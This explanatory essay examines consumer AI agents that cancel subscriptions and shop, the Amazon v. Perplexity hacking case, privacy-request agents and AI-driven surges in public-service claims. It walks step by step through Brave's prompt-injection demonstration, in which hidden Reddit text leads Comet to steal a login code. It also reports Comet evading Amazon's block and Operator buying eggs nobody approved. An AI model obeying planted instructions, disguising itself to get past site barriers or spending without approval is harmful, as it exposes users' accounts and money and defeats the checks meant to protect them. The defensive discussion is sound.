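The New York Times article *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent* (Tan, 2026) describes such a call. Muse rang Tan's dental insurer, gave his member number, answered a security question and waited on hold. Ten minutes after starting, it connected him to a representative. Tan used Muse for two weeks, with his bank accounts and email connected, and found it the most useful AI app he had tried. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, was also impressed.

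Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, encouraged people to have Muse find them $1,000 in savings, and some reported finding forgotten subscriptions, cheaper insurance and unused gift cards. TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* reports a saving of $35 and notes that many of the early success stories came from Meta employees. Muse may save the most for people who have neglected their accounts, and it may not find $1,000 for Ruth, who checks her balance before buying petrol. None of these reviewers tested enough tasks to show how often Muse makes mistakes.

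The person using Muse may also not know whether software or a human is making the call. Reuters found internal posts showing that Meta had tested using contractors to place some of the calls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). Meta turned the option on for half of its employees, who could opt out, and some warned that sensitive information could reach the contractors unintentionally. A spokesperson said Meta would release the feature only with "proper disclosures". A human caller may handle an awkward refund better than software. But Ruth might be willing to give a security answer to a program and not to a stranger in a call centre, so she needs to know beforehand whether a human will place the call.

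### Wrong cancellations, unwanted purchases and hostile pages

A cancellation can go wrong even when the agent does what the user asked. Suppose Ruth writes, "Cancel anything I don't use." Her assistant cancels a storage service she hasn't opened for a year, and the company later deletes the only copies of her photographs. She was still using the service to store them. Before cancelling anything, the assistant should show her a list with the price of each subscription, what she would lose and whether she could get it back. It should also distinguish between pausing, downgrading, cancelling and closing an account, since companies often put the buttons close together.

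Cancelling at the wrong time can cost money too. If Ruth has paid for the gym until 30 June, she may want to cancel now and keep using it until then, but some companies end access at once. Others require a month's notice, so if an agent waits until 30 June to cancel, she has to make another payment.

Agents have also bought things nobody approved. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen, which cost him $31 including delivery charges and tip. A required fingerprint scan would have stopped the purchase if Fowler had read the total before scanning.

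Such money may be harder to get back than money spent by a thief. US rules on electronic payments from bank accounts generally don't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or log-in to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. It is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under these rules. If Ruth loses control of an agent that can pay from her account, she should both disconnect it and tell the bank.

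Web pages can mislead an agent on purpose. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Brave, a company that makes a competing browser, showed in August 2025 how this could work against Comet, the AI browser made by Perplexity:

1. The attacker hid instructions in a comment on Reddit.
2. The user opened the page and asked Comet to summarise it.
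3. Comet read the comment and followed the instructions, which sent it to the user's Perplexity account to find their email address.
4. It requested a one-time login code and read the code in the user's Gmail, where they were already logged in.
5. It posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

The user had asked only for a summary. Each step used access the user already had, so a stronger password wouldn't have helped.

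When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it trained the model to spot such attacks, monitored it and required confirmation before high-impact actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. But OpenAI wrote later that year that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved. Limiting an agent's access therefore matters more than its ability to recognise a trick. An agent chasing Ruth's $90 doesn't need to be logged in to her bank, and OpenAI advises users to connect only the apps a task requires and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything."

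### Why companies make it hard to leave

A company can earn a lot from customers who mean to leave and don't. Suppose 1,000 people a month decide to cancel a $30-a-month gym membership. The gym requires a phone call and makes retention offers, and 200 of them give up and stay for an average of four more months. The gym would earn an extra $24,000 from each month's group (200 × 4 × $30). Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied card payments to ten subscription services and found that customers were much more likely to cancel when their card was replaced and they had to enter a new number. They estimated that inattention raised the sellers' revenues by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

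In the best-known legal case, the FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and knowingly made cancelling difficult. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. By the FTC's count, cancelling on a computer took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, while joining could take one or two clicks. Business Insider reported in 2022 that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the process. Amazon simplified it shortly before the FTC sued.

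In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The company settled days later, as the trial began. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to let customers cancel easily by the same method they had used to join. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, and no jury decided whether Iliad, its cancellation process, was unlawful.

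An agent threatens this kind of income because tedious steps don't make it give up. If half of the members trying to cancel used agents that always finished, the gym would lose half of its extra $24,000. That gives the gym a financial reason to block agents, though it may have other reasons too.

### The rules on cancelling

The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required companies in all industries to make cancelling as easy as signing up. On 8 July 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck the rule down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The law requires that analysis for rules with an annual effect on the economy of more than $100 million. The court did not find fault with the easy-cancellation requirement itself.

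The FTC began work on a replacement in early 2026. Meanwhile, the main federal law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which the FTC used against Amazon. The act requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, but it doesn't limit the number of clicks. Some states go further. California requires companies to let people who signed up online cancel online, and New York has a similar law.

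The European Union has a more specific rule, but it covers withdrawal from a contract rather than later cancellation. Since 19 June 2026, companies that sell to consumers through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal button wherever the customer has a legal right to withdraw. The company must label it "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The customer gives their name and identifies the contract, presses a second button to confirm, and gets a dated receipt. The right usually lasts 14 days, so the button doesn't help someone who wants to leave a subscription in month nine. Germany has required a separate cancellation button for continuing contracts since 2022.

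Standard buttons are especially useful to agents. An assistant that looks for the same words on every site is less likely to close an account by mistake, and the receipt gives it proof.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

These rules cover how a company must treat its customer, but mostly not whether the customer may have software deal with the company instead. That question is behind Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a company best known for AI search.

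Amazon first demanded that Perplexity stop using shopping bots on its site in November 2024, according to CX Today's *Amazon Sues Perplexity for Allegedly Misusing Its AI Shopping Tool*. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) says that in August 2025 it found Perplexity's Comet assistant logging in to customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to have the agent act openly, as Amazon's terms require, and Perplexity refused. Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

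The Chrome label is weaker evidence of disguise than it sounds. Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome, and other browsers built on that code also identify themselves to websites in nearly the same words. If Amazon's account is right, the new version within 24 hours is harder to explain innocently.

Perplexity defended the practice in a post that Sneos (2025) reproduces. It argued that an assistant must be "indistinguishable from you" because it acts with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and that companies have no right to discriminate between customers by their choice of AI. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing people ads. Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants they order from, and complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience.

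Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what it was allowed, and so obtained information. Users of Perplexity's Comet had logged in and invited the assistant in. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* gives the argument for Perplexity, which is that the account holder had allowed the access. Amazon replied that its own permission was also needed.

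Amazon had a strong precedent. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a website could shut out a company even though users had voluntarily shared their log-ins with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied that decision to AI agents. The district court did so on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon hadn't authorised the access. The order would have kept Comet's assistant out while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

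On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It didn't decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. It asked instead who was accessing Amazon's computers, and concluded that it was the customer. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies.
2. The assistant is neither. However advanced, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.
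3. Perplexity doesn't communicate directly with Amazon either. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser contacts Amazon.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, and Amazon's claim against Perplexity fails at the first requirement.

The panel distinguished Power Ventures on these facts. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. They reached the same result under the California law, which is broader and also covers causing access. They also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology",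 as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The third step is the easiest to challenge. Perplexity's servers determine where the browser goes next, so it is a little artificial to say that only the user is acting. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does and to treat the maker as the one acting if it does too much, though nobody has yet defined how much that is.

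Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court. The panel had ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win two claims on the evidence so far, and it expressly left others open, including claims that Perplexity is liable for harm its assistant does. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that websites now face agents that no statute lets them bar.

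The ruling may not cover agents that run remotely, and no court has settled the question. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, but ChatGPT agent uses a remote browser, and Meta says each Muse agent has its own virtual machine. If an AI company's computer contacts Amazon directly, the third step no longer works in the same way, and the facts look more like those in Power Ventures.

Customers could also be at risk, because if the user is the one accessing the site, the user also breaks its terms by sending an agent. The panel noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon is unlikely to sue Ruth over a shopping trip, but it could close her account, and she could lose her order history and any films she has bought.

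The ruling also doesn't oblige any company to admit agents, so Ruth's agent may still be blocked even though Perplexity won the argument about hacking. In September Amazon blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant (Bishop, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). In November United Airlines also announced restrictions on agents, including those that reach it through travel agencies.

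### What happened when agents made privacy requests

Since 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given people the right to ask a company to show them their data, delete it or stop selling it, and to appoint an "authorized agent" to ask for them. So far these agents have mostly been organisations, such as Consumer Reports, whose app Permission Slip sends the requests for its users.

Companies had a good reason to check who was asking. In 2019 James Pavur, a researcher at Oxford, used European privacy law to request his fiancée's data from scores of companies, with her consent. About one in four gave him information without properly checking who he was. A person who files a false access request can get someone else's address and card details.

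But some companies demanded just as much for requests that could hardly hurt anyone. When Consumer Reports had Californians ask data brokers to stop selling their information in 2020, some brokers wanted a photograph of an identity document or a selfie. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda's American arm $632,500, partly over such checks. Honda's form required eight pieces of personal information for an opt-out, although the company generally needed only two to find the customer. When an agent sent the opt-out, Honda made the customer confirm directly that they had given permission.

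Under the state's rules, if an agent asks to see or delete someone's data, the company may require signed permission and have the customer verify their identity or confirm that they appointed the agent. If the agent only asks the company to stop selling the data, which would do Ruth almost no harm if the agent were an impostor, the company may ask for signed permission but can't require the other steps.

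California has since made some of the agents' work unnecessary. Ruth's browser can automatically signal to every site not to sell her data, and companies must honour that signal. Since August 2026, data brokers have also had to act on deletion requests made through a state website, where one request goes to every registered broker.

This precedent fits cancellations better than shopping. Like a privacy request, "end my membership on 30 June" has one standard meaning. A legislature could require companies to accept that message from an agent with signed permission, and could let them confirm it by texting the number on file. An agent that browses Amazon from inside Ruth's account can do far more, and a right to use one there would be much harder to define.

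### Checks that protect people and checks that wear them down

Companies describe almost every obstacle as security, so an assistant needs a way to tell which ones really are. It can ask whether the check would stop an impostor, whether the harm an impostor could do justifies it, and whether the company also requires it of people who are joining. A code sent to Ruth's phone before someone changes her address easily passes. A third page of special offers shown to someone cancelling a gym membership fails, because it would not stop a thief and the gym does not put similar obstacles in front of people who are joining.

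| What the assistant meets | What the check does | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time code before a change of address | Protects Ruth from theft | Ask her to enter it herself |
| A security question on the phone | Protects her, though weakly | Bring her onto the call to answer |
| A call back to her old number before a refund | Protects the money | Wait, and tell her to expect the call |
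| A demand for a passport to stop marketing emails | Wears her down and collects more data | Refuse, cite any rule that applies and offer her account number |
| Repeated offers to stay | Wears her down | Decline, unless an offer meets terms she has set |
| Phone-only cancellation for a membership sold online | Wears her down | Wait on hold, and send written notice as well |
| A ban on agents | Could do either | Stop, tell her and prepare the steps for her to finish |

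The assistant shouldn't get through a protective check by itself, even if it can. It may be able to read the one-time code in Ruth's messages, but then the code no longer shows that she is present. The attack on Comet worked that way. Muse saved Tan time by answering the security question, but the insurer learned only that the caller had been told the answer. Tan could have joined the call briefly to answer the question himself, then left Muse to wait on hold.

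When a company's checks serve only to wear people down, the assistant should be persistent but honest. It can wait on hold for an hour and turn down six offers, but it can't falsely tell the gym that Ruth is moving abroad just because the gym releases members who do. It may also ask her phone company for a better price, but it shouldn't invent a rival's offer, and it should tell her all the terms of any deal before she decides. A discount of $10 a month saves $120 a year, but she may prefer to keep paying the old price if the discount requires a two-year contract with a $200 exit fee.

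A ban on agents is the hardest to classify because the company's motives may be mixed. Amazon has real security reasons for wanting to know when software is using an account, but it also earns money when people browse its pages themselves. Perplexity's fear of discrimination is reasonable, because a company that can recognise agents could show them higher prices or send them to a slower cancellation page.

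Agents can identify themselves reliably. An AI company can sign its agent's requests with a secret cryptographic key, and a website can check the signature against a published key. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT agent. The signature shows which company runs the agent, and it is harder to fake than the text a browser sends to identify itself. It doesn't show that Ruth approved the cancellation, so the company handling the cancellation may still want her confirmation.

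Agents should probably identify themselves in this way, even before the law protects them from worse treatment. A disguised agent makes it harder for a company to spot thieves, and it puts Ruth's account at risk under terms she may never have read. But some users whose agents identify themselves will be refused a service they could otherwise have had. This will most hurt people like Walter, whose poor eyesight means that a ban on agents nearly shuts him out. Legislators could reduce this harm by requiring companies that ban agents to offer an equally easy way to cancel, correct details and claim refunds.

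Until they do, Ruth's assistant has honest ways around a blocked cancellation page. It can open the right page on her phone and tell her which of the four buttons to press. It can also draft an email or letter giving notice, check that the contract allows notice in that form, and send it with her approval. If the gym keeps taking money from her bank account, she can order the bank to stop the payments, normally at least three business days before the next one. The assistant should warn her that stopping the payments doesn't end the contract, so she also needs the dated notice in case the gym sends the debt to a collector.

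## How public bodies respond when claims become cheap to make

Unlike Ruth's gym, which can choose its customers, her state has to decide every Medicaid application it receives. If agents make applications easier to send, the same number of caseworkers will have more to read. Researchers at New America, a non-profit, expect AI to increase demand in this way across American government, according to Route Fifty's *AI risks creating a ‘demand machine’ for governments, report warns* (2026). Schmitz, Hammond and Chan's study of agentic flooding is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether this is already happening.

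### What the flooding study counted

Schmitz and colleagues call a surge "agentic flooding" only if AI agents cause it and it substantially strains the service. Twice as many forms would not count if the office could process them all without trouble. They use "agents" more loosely than usual, to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web, so a person who copies a ChatGPT letter into an email can contribute to flooding. They call flooding quantitative when more requests arrive and qualitative when each request gets longer or more complex.

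They looked for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to public consultations. A language model with web access suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then gathered and criticised the evidence on most of these, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each. A case had to pass three tests:

1. There was a specific and plausible way for AI to make the request cheaper, such as writing a complaint that people can send online.
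2. Official statements or other good evidence showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
3. The public body, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 services passed, fewer than 4% of the candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Nearly nine in ten cases involved generated text. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of surges from agents that navigate government websites on their own.

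These figures don't show how common flooding is. The search started with services that looked vulnerable, which would make flooding seem more common than it is, but it left out any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI. The figures also don't prove that AI caused the surges, because the third test records what officials and other observers believe. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release.

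Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many separate bodies in different countries to have made the same mistake. That is a good reason to think AI has had some effect. But officials everywhere read the same news about AI, so their judgements are not fully independent, and an official who sees a rise in complaints may choose the most familiar explanation.

The causes of the rise in British complaints and appeals are hard to separate. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore notes that benefit appeals have risen by over 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. But the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports that complaints about benefits and tax grew by 65%, and attributes the wider increase to failing services and falling public confidence. AI and poor services may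 both contribute, since a badly treated tenant has a reason to complain and can now get AI help with the letter.

### Germany, Australia, the Netherlands and Japan

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues write that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. Detailed figures from one court, in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), suggest a smaller problem:

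| Duisburg social court | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new cases | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13% |
| New emergency applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53% |
| Cases finished | 11,275 | 10,375 | −8% |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 31.3 | 29.4 | −6% |
| Cases waiting at the end of the year | 10,831 | 11,305 | +4% |
| Average length of an ordinary case | 14.8 months | 13.7 months | −8% |

In Duisburg, only emergency applications, which make up a tenth of the court's new cases, rose by about that much. The rise began in the second half of the year, and the court thinks AI is largely responsible. Many applicants had no lawyer and used free chatbots because their German was poor or they couldn't find a specialist. (A Bundestag document gives the number of specialist lawyers as 1,619 in social law and 11,314 in employment law.) Their filings were often extremely long, and some relied on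 laws or judgments that don't exist.

But the court also mentions that a regional authority changed its policy on paying for assistants for children in nurseries, which led mostly to emergency cases. And the backlog grew partly because the court had fewer judges. If it had finished as many cases as in 2024, the backlog would have shrunk by about 425 cases, despite the extra filings.

Other German courts also report increases. Hesse's social courts received almost 20% more cases in 2025, and the rise continued into early 2026, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026). Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that ordinary claims in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Duisburg, rose by 9% to 66,308, still far below the 89,384 of 2018. Nobody knows how many of the new filings involve AI. People rarely label the ones that do, so judges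 estimate from experience, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026).

It is also too early to say whether the extra cases are weaker. Claimants won 21.2% of the cases that Saxony's social courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. But the rate had already fallen from 26.3% in 2022. If cases there take about as long as in Duisburg, many of the 2025 decisions concern cases filed before the jump. These rates also exclude 1,403 cases in which the authority gave in before a judgment.

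Politicians are already proposing restrictions before better evidence is available. According to the German newspaper taz (2026), the justice ministers of the German states called in November 2026 for measures against AI-generated emergency applications, possibly including a "protective fee". Benefit claimants currently pay no fees in these courts.

Australia's government also considered a fee, this one for freedom of information requests, which let people ask for official documents. Officials had pointed to a wave of AI-generated requests. A fee would discourage some of these, but journalists and people seeking their own files might have to pay it too.

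In the Netherlands, home owners can object to the value that their municipality puts on their property for tax. Companies file many of these objections on owners' behalf and collect fees for doing so. Schmitz and colleagues report that a reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request. Owners kept the right to object, so this measure affected the companies with a financial reason to file in bulk more than it affected individuals. (It may still have left some owners without help.)

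When comments on Japan's energy plan surged, the authorities blocked some submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and dismissed responses in batches. IP blocking is quick, but it can shut out everyone in a library because of one user, who can then switch to another connection. Dismissing copies of the same comment does less harm, as long as officials have read the argument once.

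Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and think the responses seem to work. They expect the greatest risk in services that handle claims worth a lot of money that used to be hard to write, such as tax returns and court claims. The rise in US federal cases without lawyers fits this pattern.

### How a backlog builds up

A fairly small rise in claims can cause long delays. Suppose a benefits office with no backlog decides 1,000 claims a month, and then starts to receive 1,400. Its backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 2,400 after six months. Someone who applies then will wait about 2.4 months before an official opens their claim.

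The backlog would also remain after the surge ended. If claims fell back to 1,000 a month, the office would still be 2,400 claims behind, because it would have no spare time to catch up. If claims stayed at 1,400 a month and the office hired enough staff to decide 1,500 a month, it would need two years to clear the backlog.

Longer claims cause delays too, even if nobody new applies:

| Claims received a month | Time to decide each claim | Claims decided a month | Backlog after six months |
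|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Unchanged | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 40% longer | 714 | 1,714 |
| 1,400 | 40% longer | 714 | 4,114 |
| 1,400 | 20% shorter | 1,250 | 900 |

The last row could describe an office with better software, or one whose claimants send shorter and clearer forms. To keep up with 1,400 claims a month without new staff, the office would have to cut the time it spends on each one by about 29%.

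Complainants to Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman already wait an average of 67 days before assessment, according to the ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*, which warns that delays can prolong their distress.

### What governments can do, and who bears the cost

Governments had responded explicitly to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases, usually with something small, such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sort the larger options into four groups:

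| Response | Cases | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | 14 | Japan's blocking of IP addresses | Claimants, especially those who are poor or less used to computers |
| Cut the benefit | No count given | Smaller payments, narrower eligibility or fines for failed claims | Everyone who would have received the benefit, with or without AI |
| Redesign the service | 13 | A South Korean service that checks whether court case numbers are genuine | Taxpayers, who pay before they see any saving |
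| Use AI in processing | 21 | Brazilian software to detect fake medical certificates | Taxpayers, and claimants whose cases the software gets wrong |

Friction is the fastest response to introduce, so Schmitz and colleagues expect it to become the usual response to a sudden surge in claims. Many governments can raise a fee within weeks, whereas a new computer system can take years. But in many places they can't legally charge people to apply for welfare, and some kinds of friction, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, have largely stopped working against software.

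Extra steps may deter people without agents more than people with them. Loosemore asked an agent called OpenClaw whether his council tax band, which determines his local tax bill, was fair. It told him that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and offered to take the next steps. He stopped it there, but he estimates that the whole appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p. If the council added three more forms, the agent would fill them in, while his neighbour without an agent might give up. Loosemore expects attempts to obstruct agents to start an arms race that both the government and its citizens lose.

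A fee works differently because an agent can't reduce it. Suppose Dana's $400 dispute were with a public body that charges $20 for an appeal. As in the earlier example, the appeal takes $15 worth of her effort with an agent and $180 worth without one.

| Claimant | Value without a fee | With a $20 fee | With a $20 fee, refunded if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim (5% chance), with an agent | $5 | −$15 | −$14 |
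| Strong claim (40% chance), with an agent | $145 | $125 | $133 |
| Equally strong claim, without an agent | −$20 | −$40 | −$32 |

In the first two rows, the fee works as its supporters want, because the weak appeal is no longer worth sending and the strong one is still well worth sending. But the fee gives the claimant without an agent even less reason to appeal, although her case is just as good. She now needs a 50% chance of winning to break even, up from 45%, while someone with an agent needs only 8.75%. A refund helps a little, but only if she can spare the $20 in the first place.

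A better form could help her more. If the public body replaced the blank letter with a one-page form that took her $60 worth of effort, her appeal would be worth $100 to her without any agent. The form would also limit how much an agent could write, which a fee doesn't do.

Cutting the benefit would work no matter how good agents became, because it reduces what each claim is worth. Governments may also need to cut benefits to stay within budget. Many programmes have enough money only because some eligible people never claim, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If two-thirds of eligible people claim now and everyone claims later, a fixed budget would mean cutting the average payment by a third. The cut would be smaller if the new claimants qualified for less, as they did in the Pennsylvania and French trials. A legislature should make that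 decision openly rather than keep relying on people giving up.

Using AI in processing was the most common response Schmitz and colleagues counted, though nearly all the tools handle a single step, such as sorting planning comments by sentiment. Governments are also adopting AI for other reasons. American federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of it in 2025, up 69% in a year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Seventeen of these uses support services and benefits processing at the Social Security Administration.

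These tools could shorten the backlog in the invented office, but their mistakes could harm its claimants. A detector of fake medical certificates will sometimes reject a real one, and the patient then has to prove that it is genuine. It would be safer for software to approve simple claims and sort the rest, and for a person to make any refusal.

Redesign is the most attractive option in the long run, but the 13 cases were all small changes. Germany's Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), an association of judges, suggests an easy digital route into the social courts, with help for people who need it. That could give judges the facts in a usable order and might reduce people's need for a chatbot. But the courts would have to build it while dealing with the present surge. Schmitz and colleagues therefore advise governments to check now which services are most exposed and which responses the law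 allows, so that they have alternatives to friction ready.

Some services will still have to turn people away or make them wait. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that these services should ration by open criteria that suit their purpose. Britain's information regulator, for example, prioritises complaints about information requests partly by their benefit to the public. The British Academy, which funds research, uses a partial lottery among applications that score above a set level, so applicants gain nothing by further polishing an application that is already good enough.

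### What an assistant owes other claimants

Ruth's assistant works for her, but every appeal it sends takes time that an official could spend on someone else. In the invented office, each extra claim delays everyone behind it by a thousandth of a month, or about 44 minutes. If the surge lasts another six months, 8,400 more people will apply. None of them will notice the delay from one extra claim, but it will add 8.4 months to their combined waiting time.

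Assistants shouldn't discourage people from claiming when an office is overloaded, because anyone who may be entitled to a benefit has a right to ask for it, however busy the office is. The government decides how many caseworkers to hire, and if it relied on a third of eligible people giving up, Ruth has no duty to be one of them. Holding back would also achieve little if other people's assistants kept making claims. The people most easily talked out of a claim may be those who already tend to give up.

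Unlike Ruth, a company whose assistant serves millions of people can change the standard length of an appeal from ten pages to one, and every office that receives those appeals will notice. So concern for other claimants should rarely stop an assistant from making a claim, but the assistant owes them some care in how it makes one.

An AI assistant can help public bodies by keeping submissions brief, which usually helps the user too. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* says that clear and accurate AI-assisted submissions help its staff get to the point faster, while long or invented ones can slow its responses to everyone. German judges have to examine even wrong AI-written arguments carefully, so padding may also delay the decision on the applicant's own case. But some cases are complicated, and an assistant shouldn't leave out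 relevant evidence, such as a doctor's letter, to save officials time.

When an assistant checks the merits first, as with Dana's knee scan, it also spares officials hopeless claims. The user still decides whether to pursue a weak claim. The assistant could mention that an appeal takes up officials' time, but it shouldn't exaggerate the risks or the effort to discourage the user, because that would deceive the person it works for.

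An AI assistant mustn't claim false urgency. An emergency application in Duisburg takes about 1.65 months, and an ordinary case takes nearly 14 months. Suppose a man there wants the benefits office to repay €300 for a heating bill he has already paid. He would like a quick answer, and a chatbot could easily write that his situation is desperate. But emergency cases are for people who can't wait, such as a family about to lose its electricity, and each false emergency makes them wait longer. The assistant should file his claim as an ordinary case unless paying the bill has left him without enough money for food or rent.

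Mass filing is the clearest reason for an assistant to refuse. Suppose a landlord who is angry with the council asks for 300 differently worded information requests to exhaust its staff. He has no right to an assistant's help with that. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that British public bodies can already refuse vexatious requests and those that would cost too much to answer. The test in the official guidance on vexatious requests is their burden, motive and value, whether or not software wrote them. An assistant could apply the same test and offer to write the landlord one request for the documents he actually wants.

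An AI assistant could also check whether someone else has already got the answer. Requests made through mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow are public, so the user may find the information there at once, and the council would have one fewer request to handle.

A large number of similar claims isn't always mass filing, though. If a state wrongly ends 4,000 people's cover because of one software fault, all 4,000 have good grounds for appeal, and the last should get as much help as the first. Their assistants can send short appeals that name the same fault, so the state can correct the cases together.

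Public consultations are harder, because people may treat the number of letters as a measure of support. When a go-kart track in Sydney risked losing its lease, its supporters used AI to help write 3,682 submissions to the council, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The previous record was 800. The submissions averaged about 94 words, but the operator estimated that staff would need 45 days to read them all. mySociety describes planning as often zero-sum, with one side's success being the other's failure, so both sides have a reason to send more submissions.

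An assistant can help a go-kart fan say why the track matters to him, but it shouldn't make his 3,000 fellow supporters' letters look independent by inventing a different reason for each. If they all agree, a petition would express their view more honestly and take minutes to read. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new forms of democratic participation, suggests that public bodies use software that identifies agreement among people who usually disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view. Campaigners would have much less reason to send so many, although they might invent supporters with varied opinions instead.

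Companies should also be careful about encouraging claims that users hadn't thought of. mySociety gives the example of a chatbot that asks, "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?" An assistant can help Ruth by telling her about a benefit she has never heard of. But if it offers to write a complaint every time her bus is late, it creates work for the transport authority and may do her no good.

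An assistant shouldn't secretly ration its help, for example by writing weaker appeals for people whose claims it considers less deserving. Neither the user nor the public body could see this happening, and nobody could appeal against it.

### Services designed for agents

Public bodies could also give agents a proper way in, instead of leaving them to find their way around websites designed for people.

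In August 2025, the British government announced plans for its own AI agent (*AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*). It asked AI companies to help build a prototype over six to twelve months, starting with jobs and skills. Later versions might help people who move home to update their driving licence, register with a doctor and register to vote. Use would be optional, and the government said the service could reach the whole country from late 2027 if each stage worked.

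An official agent like this would suit Ruth's change of address, since the government could connect it directly to her records and she wouldn't need to share a password. It would be less suitable for an appeal, because the government that refused her claim would also be advising her on whether to fight the refusal, and it would have a financial interest in her giving up. For disputes, she should be able to use an independent agent or adviser with the same access to her records.

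Boston is experimenting with giving other people's AI agents access to city resources through a secure layer, which the Burnes Center for Social Change at Northeastern University describes as a middle path between blocking agents and admitting them without controls. An agent could get the current official parking rules from this layer instead of inferring them from an old web page. The city could also limit how many requests each agent makes, to stop any one agent from booking every slot at a popular service. Boston has reason to expect more demand if this works. When it introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

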